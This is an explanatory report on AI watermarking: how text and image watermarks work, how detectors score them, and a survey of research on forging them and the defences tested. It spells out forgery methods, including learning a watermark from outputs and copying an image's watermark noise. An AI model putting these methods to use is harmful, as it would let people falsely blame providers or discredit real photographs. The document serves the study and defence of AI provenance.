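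The percentages also have limitations. "Human-influenced" doesn't mean a person wrote the words, because an agent may write its own post after its owner tells it to. The method leaves out the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts, and Li had no posts of known origin to test it on.

Li mainly checks the method against the shutdown. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li contradicts himself about the restart, writing in one passage that accounts with regular timing return later because their owners have to notice the outage and log in again, and in another that they return sooner because they need no manual set-up. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the shutdown only weakly supports the method.

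Cobus Greyling, of the software company Kore.ai, goes further than Li. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes him as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction" on the site. A person does set up and instruct each agent, but by that standard almost no AI output would count as a model's own. The standard would also treat an agent following a general instruction the same as a person dictating a manifesto.

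There is also evidence that models did write much of Moltbook. The blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent and got posts similar to the others, according to Platformer. Like repeating a chatbot prompt, this shows that an agent could have written such posts, but not that one wrote any particular post.

Timing can be stronger evidence when it rules out a human typist. *Autoreflection* (2026) examined an account called eudaemon_0, which produced 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Some comments of 500 to 760 characters arrived within milliseconds of each other. No one can type that fast, although a person could have prepared the text in advance. Moltbook later introduced a test to keep out human impostors and briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing to prove that it was an AI.

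## What a text watermark match proves

Anyone can put a provider's name on a screenshot or a forum account. A text watermark is harder to fake because it is in the choice of words. A detector can find it even in a pasted copy with no link, account or metadata. How much a match proves about a text's origin depends on how the watermark got into it.

### How the pattern gets into the words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could easily continue with "overcast" or "grey", with little difference to the reader, but is very unlikely to continue with "sugary".

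A language model normally uses a random number to choose each token. Watermarking software instead calculates that number from the watermark key and the last few tokens. The result still looks random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation at every position and check whether the text keeps using the words those numbers made more likely. A single match means nothing, because many people would have written the same word anyway, but a consistent preference over a few hundred words is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

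The simplest version is the green list, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. At each position, the software uses the calculated number to split the vocabulary into a green list, which might hold a quarter of all tokens, and a red list of the rest. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before the draw. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, "overcast" becomes more likely. The lists change with the preceding words, so "grey" may be the green one elsewhere. "Sugary" stays unlikely even when green, because the small bonus can't make up for how badly it fits.

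A larger bonus or a shorter green list makes the watermark easier to detect in short passages, but a larger bonus also makes the model more likely to produce words it would not otherwise have used.

### From word counts to a score

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It works out the green list again at each position and counts the green tokens. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the score as

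$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $G$ is the number of green ones, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top line is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would produce. The bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation in that count.

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary. Without a watermark, about 50 tokens should be green. The detector finds 90:

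$$z = \frac{90 - 50}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 6.5.$$

An exact calculation puts the chance of 90 or more green tokens in an unmarked passage at about one in 1.5 billion. The usual bell-curve approximation understates this chance, giving one in 30 billion, because it is inaccurate this far from the average. The exact probability is the false positive rate for a detector that reports a match at 90 or more, as *BiMark* (2025) explains. A newspaper that tested a million unmarked passages would almost certainly never see such a score.

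The calculation assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others, like a separate coin toss. A passage that repeats a slogan twenty times also repeats the slogan's colours, so a well-designed detector counts a repeated phrase only once.

The calculation also assumes that the writer chose the words without any influence from the key. A forger who studies many genuine outputs may learn which words the key tends to favour, and can then break that assumption by using those words in a text of their own. If 90 of the 200 tokens are green, the score is 6.5, the same as for a genuine reply with 90 green tokens. The score would also be 6.5 if the model wrote 95 green tokens and someone later replaced five of them with tokens that weren't green.

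The one in 1.5 billion figure is the probability of such a score if the words had no connection to the key, not the probability that the provider's model didn't write the text.

### SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark

SynthID-Text replaces the green list with a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three rounds. The software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. The key and the preceding tokens (four in the experiments) determine a score of 0 or 1 for every word in each round. The software pairs the candidates at random and keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, breaking ties at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token. Most experiments used 30 rounds.

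Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, and the software draws two candidates for a single round. "Grey" can win only if the software draws it twice, which happens a quarter of the time, so the probability of "overcast" rises to 75%. With different preceding words, the scores may be reversed. Averaged over many such cases, each word keeps its 50% probability, whereas a green list changes the model's probabilities even on average.

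After writing "2 + 2 =", the model might give "4" a probability of 99%. Even if the key assigns 0 to "4" and 1 to every alternative, one round of the tournament lowers that probability only to about 98%. Passages full of exact facts therefore carry little of the watermark, however many rounds the tournament has.

The detector can score a text by averaging the 0s and 1s assigned to its tokens. With 200 tokens and 30 rounds, there are 6,000 values, and an unmarked text should have about 3,000 ones, with a standard deviation of about 39. A text with 3,253 ones, or 54%, would have a $z$ of about 6.5, so an average only slightly above half can be strong evidence against chance.

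Some detectors use a trained program instead of this formula. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) recommends training one on at least 10,000 example texts. *TextSeal* (2026) uses a $z$-score instead of SynthID-Text's trained "Bayesian" detector, and warns that a false positive in legal or regulatory use can amount to a wrongful accusation. One advantage of a formula is that an outside expert can check the stated error rate, but checking the score still requires the key.

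Hugging Face explains that models that split text into tokens the same way can share a watermark and a detector. If a company's models share a watermark, a match points to the group rather than to a single model.

The tournament doesn't prevent forgery. With a fixed key, the same preceding words always make the same next words more likely, so genuine outputs partly reveal which words the key promotes. Dathathri and colleagues list forgery as a known weakness of this kind of watermark. Hugging Face advises developers to store the watermark's settings privately, because other people may otherwise be able to reproduce the watermark.

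### Soundness and three stronger guarantees

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, combine robustness with the kind of unforgeability that covers only text far from any genuine output. They distinguish both from soundness, which protects against chance, and add recoverability:

- *Soundness*: a person who acts independently of the keys can't write text that the detector wrongly flags.
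- *Recoverability*: if a text is close to a genuine output, the detector can reproduce the original passage.

Each of the four guarantees allows a negligible chance of failure. All except soundness hold against an attacker with realistic computing power who can send the model any prompts and can at least submit texts to the detector.

The $z$-score of 6.5 is evidence only of soundness, which covers people who act independently of the keys. Genuine outputs and detector results both depend on the keys, so these people have seen neither. This is true of a novelist writing in 1950, but not of someone who uses the chatbot every day. Lin and colleagues point out that even an honest writer may fall outside the guarantee, for example by reading watermarked replies and then thoroughly rewriting them.

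Robustness and unforgeability fit together in one condition:

$$\text{Ver}(\zeta) = 1 \iff \Phi(\zeta, y) = 1 \text{ for some output } y \text{ that the attacker obtained}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the text under test, $\text{Ver}(\zeta) = 1$ means it passes the detector, and $\Phi$ is the rule that decides whether two texts are close. The watermark is robust if every close text passes, and unforgeable if only close texts pass.

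Much therefore depends on $\Phi$. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single rule could capture every judgement about attribution, which is partly why they want the detector to recover the source text as well.

### A watermark built from signatures

A digital signature is a short code that only the holder of a secret key can create for a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), Fairoze, Garg and colleagues hid such a signature in a model's text. The watermark is unforgeable, and the detector contains no secret. But an ordinary signature fails if even one character of the signed message changes. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) found this limitation in both that scheme and its own unforgeable one, and proposed looking for a signature that tolerates small changes.

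Lin and colleagues built one and used it in a watermark:

1. The model writes a block of text in the normal way.
2. The software calculates a fingerprint of the block and signs it. Unlike an ordinary fingerprint, this one allows a checker to tell whether another block is close to the original.
3. The software hides the fingerprint and its signature in the word choices of the next block, then does the same for each block after that.
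4. The detector extracts the hidden data from each block. It checks that the signature is valid and that the block before it is close to the signed fingerprint.

A forger would have to break the signature scheme to create a new signature. If the forger instead reused a genuine signature on a very different text, the text would not match the fingerprint. If the text is close to the original, the detector can use the fingerprint to work out which parts changed and restore the original block, without the model, the prompt or a stored copy of the reply.

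A match then means that the text contains a long enough run of blocks that are close to consecutive blocks of one genuine response. The guarantee covers neither the text around the run nor the run's last block, which carries the signature for the block before it but has no checked signature of its own. A long document can therefore match because it quotes a genuine passage, even if a person wrote everything else. The recovered passage would show a reader which part came from the model.

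The proof assumes secure signatures and hash functions, which is standard in cryptography. The version with a secret detector also uses special error-correcting codes, whose security rests on a stronger assumption about how hard it is to solve a certain kind of equation with random errors. Robustness also requires the model to have enough real choices in each block to hide the signature there, but the protection against forgery does not depend on this condition.

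Several obstacles make this construction hard to use in a chatbot. It measures closeness by counting substituted bits in strings of equal length, so inserting a single word shifts everything after it and can make the blocks look unrelated. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out many ways of removing a watermark. They expect that a version that handles insertions and deletions is achievable, but have not built it. Each block must also be much longer than the signature it carries, and ordinary signatures are hundreds of bits long, so a short reply may not have room for one. The paper gives proofs but does not test the construction on a working language model. Neither Anthropic's description of Claude's watermark nor the SynthID-Text paper claims unforgeability.

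### When a genuine watermark supports a changed meaning

Even a perfect implementation would leave the problem of small edits, because robustness and attribution pull in different directions:

1. A useful watermark must survive small edits. People correct spelling, cut sentences and swap words, and a watermark that disappeared each time would identify very little.
2. A small edit can reverse what a sentence means.
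3. A watermark can therefore survive an edit that reverses the meaning, and a match then appears to confirm something the model never expressed.

Suppose a model writes a 200-token guide to a summer festival that includes the sentence "The last bus leaves after the concert." Someone changes "after" to "before". In the green-list example, with 90 green tokens, the edit can change the colour of the new word and of the tokens whose green lists depend on it. If each list depends on one preceding token, at most two green tokens turn red and $z$ falls from 6.5 to 6.2. If each list depends on four, at most five turn red and $z$ is still 5.7. Both scores are well above the threshold of 4 that Pang and colleagues used, so the detector still reports a match even though the guide now misinforms visitors about the last bus.

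The second premise is hard to deny, so the replies focus on the first premise and on what a match appears to confirm. The simplest reply is to claim less, as Anthropic does when it treats a mark only as a signal that Claude processed the content. On that reading, a match on the festival guide is correct, because Claude wrote nearly all of it. But a match read this way doesn't support attributing a particular harmful statement to the model, which is what an accuser wants to do.

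#### Detectors tied to meaning

A watermark needs to survive harmless edits, but not every small edit. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* describes a method that trains a model on groups of texts so that a paraphrase gets nearly the same internal representation as the original, while a version with the opposite sentiment or added abuse gets a very different one. The representation of the whole text determines the green list. If someone reverses the meaning, the detector computes a different list, and the text no longer has an unusually high share of green words.

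In experiments on two standard benchmarks, the method resisted paraphrasing intended to remove the watermark, and the watermark remained easy to detect. The method also resisted the two kinds of malicious edit it targets, reversed sentiment and inserted toxic content. This is good evidence that a watermark can treat edits of similar size differently. The festival guide is a harder case because "before" is no more negative or abusive than "after". The experiments don't show that the trained model would detect a changed time, dose or date.

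The method also works differently from Claude's watermark. A model paraphrases a finished text, and the meaning of that text determines the green list. A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, so the meaning of the whole reply isn't yet available to determine the list. The paper discusses an extension to chatbot replies, but its main experiments use existing texts.

#### Signals that reveal an edit

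A second signal can indicate that someone has edited the text, as in the Bileve scheme of Zhou and colleagues. In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise Bileve because its signature can fail even on unedited text, when the detector divides the words into tokens differently from the model. They also report that Bileve causes a roughly sixfold increase in perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a text looks to a language model.

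One method puts two tournament watermarks into every token. One depends only on the token before it and survives most edits. The other depends on all the preceding text, so an edit disrupts the signal in everything after it. The method labels text "Intact" if both signals are strong, "Tampered" if only the robust one is strong, and "No-Watermark" without the robust signal. In tests with two small research models and two sets of prompts, it detected tampering more than 66 percentage points more often than the best single-signal watermark, at a 1% false alarm rate.

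"Tampered" would be a useful warning about the festival guide, but the detector would give the same warning if someone had only corrected a misspelt name. It ignores changes in spacing and look-alike characters, but not changes in wording. A newspaper's quotation of only the second half of a genuine reply would probably get the same verdict, because the fragile signal depends on the missing first half. The verdict therefore shows that the text is not exactly what the model wrote, but not whether the difference matters.

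#### Recovering the source text

Recoverability would settle that remaining question. A detector with this property would return the original sentence, so anyone could see that "after" had become "before" without the detector having to assess meaning. The stronger form of Lin and colleagues' guarantee requires every recovered passage to come from an output the attacker obtained, since otherwise a forger might cause the detector to return an invented original.

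This is the most complete reply to the argument, because the reader can accept all three steps and still have what they need to correct the conclusion. It is also the furthest from practical use, for the same reasons that hold back the signature watermark in general. Until it is in use, the original sentence has to come from another source, such as the provider's log or the user's own copy.

### Public and private detectors

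Green-list watermarks and SynthID-Text use the same key to place the watermark and to check for it. If a company published its detector along with the key, anyone could watermark any text. The company can instead keep the key on its own servers and check texts that people submit.

Opening a watermark-checking service to everyone would let a journalist, a rival company or an accused user test a claim without permission. It would also let a forger submit drafts, keep the ones that pass, and learn a little about the key from each answer. A numerical score would reveal more than a plain yes or no. People who want to remove a watermark could keep editing the text until it no longer matched. Limiting the number of checks would slow down both forgers and people removing watermarks, but it would also slow down newsrooms with many texts to test.

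Restricting access to the detector, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for text, reduces this feedback but leaves the accused company in control of an important piece of evidence. The company decides who may run the detector, and outsiders must trust it to use the right key and report the result honestly.

Cryptography can, in principle, let anyone check a watermark without letting them forge it. Fairoze and colleagues use one key to sign and another to check, so publishing the detector doesn't let anyone create new signatures. The public version of the watermark from Lin and colleagues stays unforgeable even when the attacker has the checking key. The conflict between public checking and protection against forgery therefore comes from the methods companies use today, not from watermarking itself. But Lin and colleagues' public version is less robust than their secret version, which tolerates changes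 to a fixed share of bits. The public version tolerates only a very small share, which shrinks towards zero as blocks get longer, and the opening part of each block must not change at all.

When a watermark detector is private, outsiders have difficulty establishing even that a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (September 2026), Desyatirikov tried to establish this for Claude using only prompts and replies. A published test, run in ten configurations, never found a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic states that the model has one. In experiments on an open model, a small difference in how the software treats phrases already in the prompt left the watermark active but prevented the test from detecting it. This could explain the Claude result, but whether Claude's software works this way is unknown.

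A redesigned test measured how far Claude's choice between near-equal words shifted with the preceding text. Fable's choices shifted by 57 percentage points, against 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the uneven spread of refusals broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the verdict under his plan was "inconclusive". An open model with no watermark also showed a shift of 59 points under similar conditions. By early November, Anthropic had listed the two other Claude models as marked, and one of them then showed a shift as large as Fable's, with no refusals. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the likelier explanation but doesn't rule out the alternatives. An organisation with access to Anthropic's detector could have submitted a few long replies instead, but it would have had to trust the company's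 answer.

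## Experiments in forging text watermarks, and the defences tested

A forger who wants to blame a provider for a harmful text has to make it pass the provider's detector without knowing the watermark key. To test whether this is possible, researchers watermark an open model (one that anyone can download), collect its outputs as an outsider would, use them to forge new text, and check that text with the real key. The success rate means little without the detector's false positive rate, because a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary text in ten will also accept many clumsy forgeries.

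In 2023, *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* showed that one model could learn another's watermark, and in 2024 Jovanović and colleagues made forgery cheap and fairly reliable. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested forgery on SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used far less data. In September 2026, *MarkSec* compared existing methods by a common standard.

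| Experiment | Watermarked model | What the forger had | Forgeries that succeeded | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* | Llama 2-Chat 7B, green list | Watermarked outputs | More than half of the harmful answers | 1% |
| Jovanović and colleagues | Llama 7B and 13B, green list | 30,000 outputs and the watermark's design | 80–86% | 0.1% |
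| An and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 3B, green list | About 10,000 outputs | 51–97% | 0.1% (intended) |
| An and colleagues | The same models, SynthID-Text | About 10,000 outputs | 80–87% for creative writing, 1–8% for book reports | 0.1% (intended) |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, six designs | 100 pairs of texts | 29–62% | About 0.003% for four of the designs |
| *MarkSec* | Open models, green list | Outputs, prompts and word probabilities | 98–100%, or 47–64% if quality also counts | 1% (intended) |

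### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* trained Alpaca-7B on watermarked outputs from Llama 2-Chat 7B, which its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests. Llama 2-Chat gave no harmful answers to a standard set of toxic questions, while Alpaca answered 71% of them harmfully after this training. Alpaca had answered 80% harmfully beforehand, so the attack gave Llama 2-Chat's watermark to a model that already produced harmful answers.

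The copied watermark was fairly weak. The harmful answers had a median length of 593 tokens and a median p-value (the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high) of 0.002. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would find the watermark in more than half of these answers, but one set to 0.1% would find it in fewer than half. For 200-token excerpts, the median p-value was 0.04, so even the 1% detector would miss the watermark in most of them.

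The watermark's design also greatly affected how well forgery worked. In separate tests, a model trained on 640,000 outputs produced 200-token texts with a median p-value of about one in a million when the green list depended on one preceding token. When it depended on two, the median was 0.1, which is hardly evidence of a watermark. The paper concluded that people could use watermarks to detect AI text but should not use them to blame a particular model.

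Jovanović and colleagues showed that a longer context gave less protection against forgery than earlier researchers had thought. Their main target was a green-list variant with a context of three preceding tokens, which those researchers had considered safe. The method estimates which words the key makes more likely by comparing watermarked text with ordinary text, and another model then uses those words more often. The forger knew the watermark's design but had neither the key nor access to the detector.

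A forgery counted as successful only if the watermark detector flagged it at a false positive rate of 0.1% and GPT-4 rated its quality at least 6.5 out of 10. With Mistral 7B as the forger's model, 80% to 86% of forgeries succeeded. Forgery was harder on another variant with a longer context, in which all three preceding tokens jointly determined the list, but 54% to 77% still succeeded.

Harmful requests did not reduce the success rate. On a hand-picked set of strongly harmful questions, 83% to 87% of the forgeries succeeded against the main target. The larger watermarked model refused all of these questions, while the forger's model refused only 4%. The forger had learned the watermark entirely from harmless replies.

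Raising the detector's threshold would not have solved the problem. In the main tests, the median p-value of the forged texts was about one in a billion or lower, similar to that of the example genuine reply with 90 green tokens out of 200. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one text in a million would have flagged more than half of the forgeries as watermarked.

The widely quoted price of "under $50" for forging a text watermark is an estimate, not what anyone paid to forge a commercial one. Jovanović and colleagues queried open Llama models and calculated that 30,000 such queries would cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 API prices. A forger would pay this once and could then produce any number of texts. In one of the tests, about 10,000 queries gave similar results.

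### A test on SynthID-Text

An and colleagues assumed the forger knew nothing about the watermark's design. They trained a small model on the watermarked outputs and used what it had learned to steer another model's word choices. On creative-writing prompts, 80% to 87% of the forgeries passed as SynthID-Text at an intended false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 94% to 96% of genuine outputs.

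The same method almost completely failed on book reports, where only 8% of the forgeries passed in one test and 1% in the other. These results contradict An and colleagues' conclusion that their method has a "universal ability to learn and imitate artificial statistical bias". The forger may have learned the watermark mainly for creative writing, because the creative-writing prompts came from the same collection as the training data.

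The stated false positive rate also seems too low. At the 0.1% setting, the detector should have flagged one unmarked text in a thousand, but it flagged 2% to 10% of the texts that the forger's models wrote before they learned anything about the watermark. The rate of 80% or more on creative writing is still far above this baseline, but the 1% and 8% on book reports are close to it.

With the green-list watermark, forgeries passed more often than genuine replies in two of four tests (97% against 74%, and 75% against 61%). In a third, they passed less often (51% against 65%). In the fourth, 70% of genuine replies passed, but two tables in the paper give different rates for forgeries, 85% and 64%. A forger can push the favoured words harder than the provider does, so an unusually strong match is not evidence that a text is genuine.

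These tests used forging models from the same family as the watermarked ones. When An and colleagues imitated watermarked models from two other families, only 35% to 42% of the forgeries passed at the 0.1% setting. They used a language model to measure how natural the texts were, but did not require a forgery to be harmful or to answer the prompt well.

### Later tests of the same methods

Forging methods often did worse when other researchers tried them. When An and colleagues re-ran Jovanović and colleagues' 2024 method, only 4% to 28% of its forgeries passed, compared with the 80% or more originally reported. Huang and colleagues re-ran An and colleagues' method and got between 0.25% and 56%, depending on the watermark and the forger's model. The watermark settings, models and tasks differed each time, so these results don't show that the original ones were wrong, only that a published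 rate may not hold for a different set-up.

Part of the difference comes from what researchers count as a success. Huang and colleagues gave the forger a finished text to rewrite, and counted the result only if it passed the detector and kept the original meaning. Someone who wants to attribute a specific false statement to a provider needs both. In the best case for An and colleagues' method, 94% of the rewrites passed the detector, but only 56% also kept the meaning.

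Huang and colleagues' method trains a small model to rewrite text the way the watermarked model does. Training required only 100 pairs of a text and the watermarked model's rewrite of it, with no knowledge of the watermark or access to the detector. Across six watermark designs and five forging models, 29% to 62% of the rewrites succeeded as forgeries. Each test used 400 texts of 500 tokens.

The new method improved mainly on the amount of data needed, not the success rate. On an ordinary green-list watermark, it succeeded 52% to 58% of the time. The 2023 approach, trained on 10,000 pairs, succeeded 36% to 60% of the time and did slightly better for two of the five forging models. The paper's abstract compares 62% with 6%, but those figures come from a single, less common watermark design.

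The 62% figure is open to doubt. The listed settings include a detection threshold for each of the four green-list designs but not for this one. Doubling the training data reduced the success rate against it from about 61% to 25%. A model trained to forge a different watermark, with a different key, also succeeded against it 47% of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overlapping weaknesses in the two designs. But a detector that responds only to its own key should almost never accept such text, so the detector tested here may have accepted some texts for other reasons.

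*MarkSec* introduces no forging method of its own, which makes bias towards any one method less likely. The best result it reports is for a method that can use the watermarked model's word probabilities, which is more access than the forger had in the earlier experiments. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forgeries, but only 47% to 64% both passed the detector and scored at least 3 from an automatic judge of text quality. The detector's target false positive rate was 1%, but the researchers did not separately measure the actual rate.

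So between a third and a half of these forgeries fooled the detector but were poor text. They could still be used for false attribution, because an accuser could publish the detector's result even if readers noticed that a clumsy paragraph didn't sound like Claude.

### Traces in forged text

A provider's software has the key, so it can favour green tokens equally well after common and rare phrases. A forger has to infer which tokens are green from a limited collection of outputs, and can do this mainly for phrases that appear often in it. In forged text, whether a token is green therefore depends partly on how common the preceding phrase is.

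Gloaguen and colleagues used this difference to test whether a watermarked text is forged. They calculate the correlation $S$ between the colour of each token and the frequency of its phrase in a large collection of text. Some correlation also occurs in genuine replies, because a model has little choice of words in the middle of a stock phrase. For comparison, the provider's model therefore writes a new text from the same opening words, and the test measures the difference:

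$$Z = \frac{S_{\text{disputed}} - S_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{1/T + 1/T'}}.$$

Here $T$ and $T'$ are the numbers of tokens in the two texts. If the disputed text is genuine, $Z$ should be near zero, and it will fall outside ±2.58 only about 1% of the time. For two texts of 500 tokens each, the correlations must differ by about 0.16 to reach that threshold. At 3,000 tokens each, a difference of 0.07 is enough, so a weak trace is easier to find in longer texts.

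The experiments used Llama 2 7B and forgeries made with the methods of 2023 and 2024. The test wrongly flagged about 1% of genuine watermarked texts as forged.

| Length of text | Share of forgeries caught |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 16–62% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37–93% |
| 2,000 tokens | 73–100% |
| 3,000 tokens | 91–100% |

Three thousand tokens is roughly 2,200 English words, which is much longer than most chatbot replies. Gloaguen and colleagues reached this length by joining shorter texts from the same source. An investigator could do the same with a series of posts from one account, but would need good reason to believe that the posts all came from the same source.

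For a single text of 500 tokens, the test is 16 to 62 times as likely to flag a forgery as a genuine reply, so a positive result is useful. But in the hardest setting it misses 84% of forgeries, so a provider can't treat a text as genuine just because the test found no trace of forgery.

The test has no guaranteed detection rate. Gloaguen and colleagues expect that forgers who adapt how they learn the watermark may avoid leaving the same trace. The test also assumes that nobody has leaked the key, since a forger with it could favour words exactly as the provider does. The test is not meant for altered-output forgery.

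Like the detector, this test requires the key, so the accused company would normally run it. An independent expert could check the result only with confidential access to the key.

### Several keys instead of one

Aremu and colleagues tried to prevent forgers from learning a usable watermark. In their scheme, the provider has several keys and picks one at random for each reply. The detector checks a text against every key and accepts it as genuine only if exactly one matches. A forger who collects many replies gets a mixture of watermarks, and text that imitates the mixture tends to match several keys.

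The detector's rule is as important as the extra keys. In one experiment with four keys, a detector that accepted a match with any key passed 48% to 54% of the harmful forgeries as genuine. When the detector required exactly one match, it passed 1% to 6%. Jovanović and colleagues had already found that forgery could succeed against a provider with several keys.

The scheme also limits how much a forger can gain from collecting more replies. Suppose there are $m$ keys, and a forged text matches each one independently with probability $q$. The probability of exactly one match is

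$$m\,q\,(1-q)^{m-1}.$$

The chance that a forged text matches exactly one key is highest when $q = 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of keys and $q$ is the chance of matching any given key. If the forger imitates the watermarks too weakly, the text usually matches no key, and if too strongly, it usually matches more than one. With four keys, the limit is $0.75^3$, or about 42%, however many replies the forger collects. The limit is 50% with two keys, and adding more keys never lowers it below about 37%.

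This limit holds only if the forger cannot sort the collected replies by key and the forged text matches each key independently and with the same probability. Aremu and colleagues point out that keeping the keys secret guarantees neither condition. Even when both hold, the limit is much weaker than unforgeability.

The experiments used open models, mostly with 7 billion parameters, and four green-list watermarks. A forgery counted as successful if the text was harmful and a detector with an intended overall false positive rate of 1% identified it as watermarked.

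| What the forger did | Success with one key | Success with four keys |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated the favoured words | 64–87% | 15–26% |
| Trained a model on the outputs | 74–82% | 1–6% |

Aremu and colleagues write in their summary that the success rate fell "from as high as 87%" to "as low as 1%". These figures come from different attacks. One fell from 87% with one key to 15% with four, and the other fell from 74% to 1%.

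The scheme worked much less well when the forger could separate the keys. Forgers who received example replies labelled by key succeeded up to 65% of the time. In a more realistic test, forgers had to sort unlabelled replies themselves. They succeeded up to 62% of the time against a watermark with one fixed green list, and up to 45% against one whose list changed with the preceding words. Both rates are above the 42% limit because the first condition no longer held. When the forger didn't know the watermark's design, success against the changing list fell to 1% or less at the largest sample size, but the fixed list remained vulnerable.

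Using four keys makes the detector slightly less sensitive, because it needs a higher threshold to keep the overall false positive rate the same. It missed 3% of genuine texts with four keys and none with one. The scheme also does not protect against altered-output forgery, since a genuine reply with a few changed words still matches exactly one key.

An unsuccessful forgery can also give the provider evidence. A failed forgery looks like ordinary unmarked text if the provider uses only one key, but if it uses several, the forgery may match two or more of them, which should happen with fewer than 1% of genuine replies. Suppose a quarter of someone's forgeries do this, independently of one another. If the forger publishes ten, there is a 94% chance that at least one exposes the campaign. But a document in which an honest user has combined parts of several replies can also match more than one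 key, so Aremu and colleagues recommend a review rather than an automatic accusation.

### What carries over to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

None of these seven papers tests the live text watermark of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. An and colleagues' experiment with SynthID-Text comes closest, but it used Llama models with at most 8 billion parameters. The 87% on creative writing and the 1% on book reports are not estimates of how often someone could forge Claude's watermark.

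These papers report no live tests on commercial watermarks, but that is not evidence that the watermarks are secure. To tell whether a forgery has worked, researchers need a detector that checks for the provider's key. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their text detectors, so most outsiders could not run this check.

Keeping the detector private offers less protection than it appears to. Jovanović et al., An et al. and Huang et al. all measured their success rates on the assumption that the forger could not use the detector. Access would make forgery easier. Jovanović et al. found that success rose to almost 100% when they counted the best of five forged replies, and a forger would normally need a detector to identify the best one. Without a detector, the forger has to publish texts that may fail and, if the provider uses several keys, may reveal the attempt.

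A commercial watermark could be easier or harder to forge than those on the research models, depending on its settings. Huang and colleagues took most of their settings from the defaults of a public toolkit, and a company may choose different ones. In the 2023 experiments, a weaker preference for green words was much harder to learn. With a context of one preceding token, halving the strength of that preference raised the imitating model's median p-value from about one in a million to 0.02. But the same change weakened the watermark in genuine replies, so a provider can't make forgery harder this way without missing more of its own text.

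SynthID-Text used a context of four preceding tokens in its developers' experiments, which should make it harder to learn than a watermark that depends on one or two. The successful forgeries of creative writing show that the longer context does not always prevent forgery. The forgery method failed on book reports, so a forger might do well with one kind of text and badly with another.

One reason to expect more forgeries to succeed in practice is that forgers could use larger models. The forging models in Huang and colleagues' main tests had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the best open models of 2026. In *MarkSec*, many more forgeries failed on text quality than on watermark detection. A more capable model would probably write better text, although it might not learn the watermark any better.

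If the provider changed its watermark key, the outputs a forger had already collected would not help forge text under the new key. But the provider must keep checking old keys if it wants to recognise replies from before the change, so a forgery based on an old key would still pass. Each additional key also requires a higher detection threshold to keep the false positive rate the same. If the detector reported which key matched, an investigator could compare the key's dates of use with the date claimed for the text. For example, a reply supposedly written in November that matches a key retired in June would need an explanation.

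## Forged image watermarks and misleading signed metadata

Researchers who forged text watermarks onto new writing needed at least 100 examples of a model's output, and usually thousands. With some image watermarks, a forger needs only one marked picture. Many AI images also carry signed metadata, which is much harder to forge but can mislead people even when every statement in it is true.

### Why one picture can be enough

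A picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values, and software can change many of them slightly without anyone noticing. An image watermark therefore has far more room than a text watermark, which can only use the choice of words. PPC Land lists cropping, compression, filters and screenshots as edits that Google's SynthID is meant to survive. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax image of the US politician Mitch McConnell that still carried the watermark after people had screenshotted it and shared it on several platforms.

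Some watermarks change the pixels of a finished image, while others are added before the image is generated. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image that fits the prompt remains. The provider can hide a pattern in the starting noise. To check an image, the detector runs the diffusion model's steps backwards to estimate the starting noise, then uses the watermark key to look for the pattern.

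Anyone with a similar model can run the process backwards without the key, and many such models are free to download. Even if the key stays secret, a forger can therefore copy the noise from a marked picture into another picture without being able to read the pattern, much as someone can photocopy a signature they can't read.

### New images and marked photographs

A forger can use a copied watermark to generate a new image that carries it, such as violent propaganda that the provider's own model would have refused to make. A forger can also add the watermark to an existing picture with almost no visible change. A real photograph of a bombed hospital would then seem to have been generated by an AI company's model. People would blame the company for faking it, and whoever bombed the hospital could dismiss the evidence.

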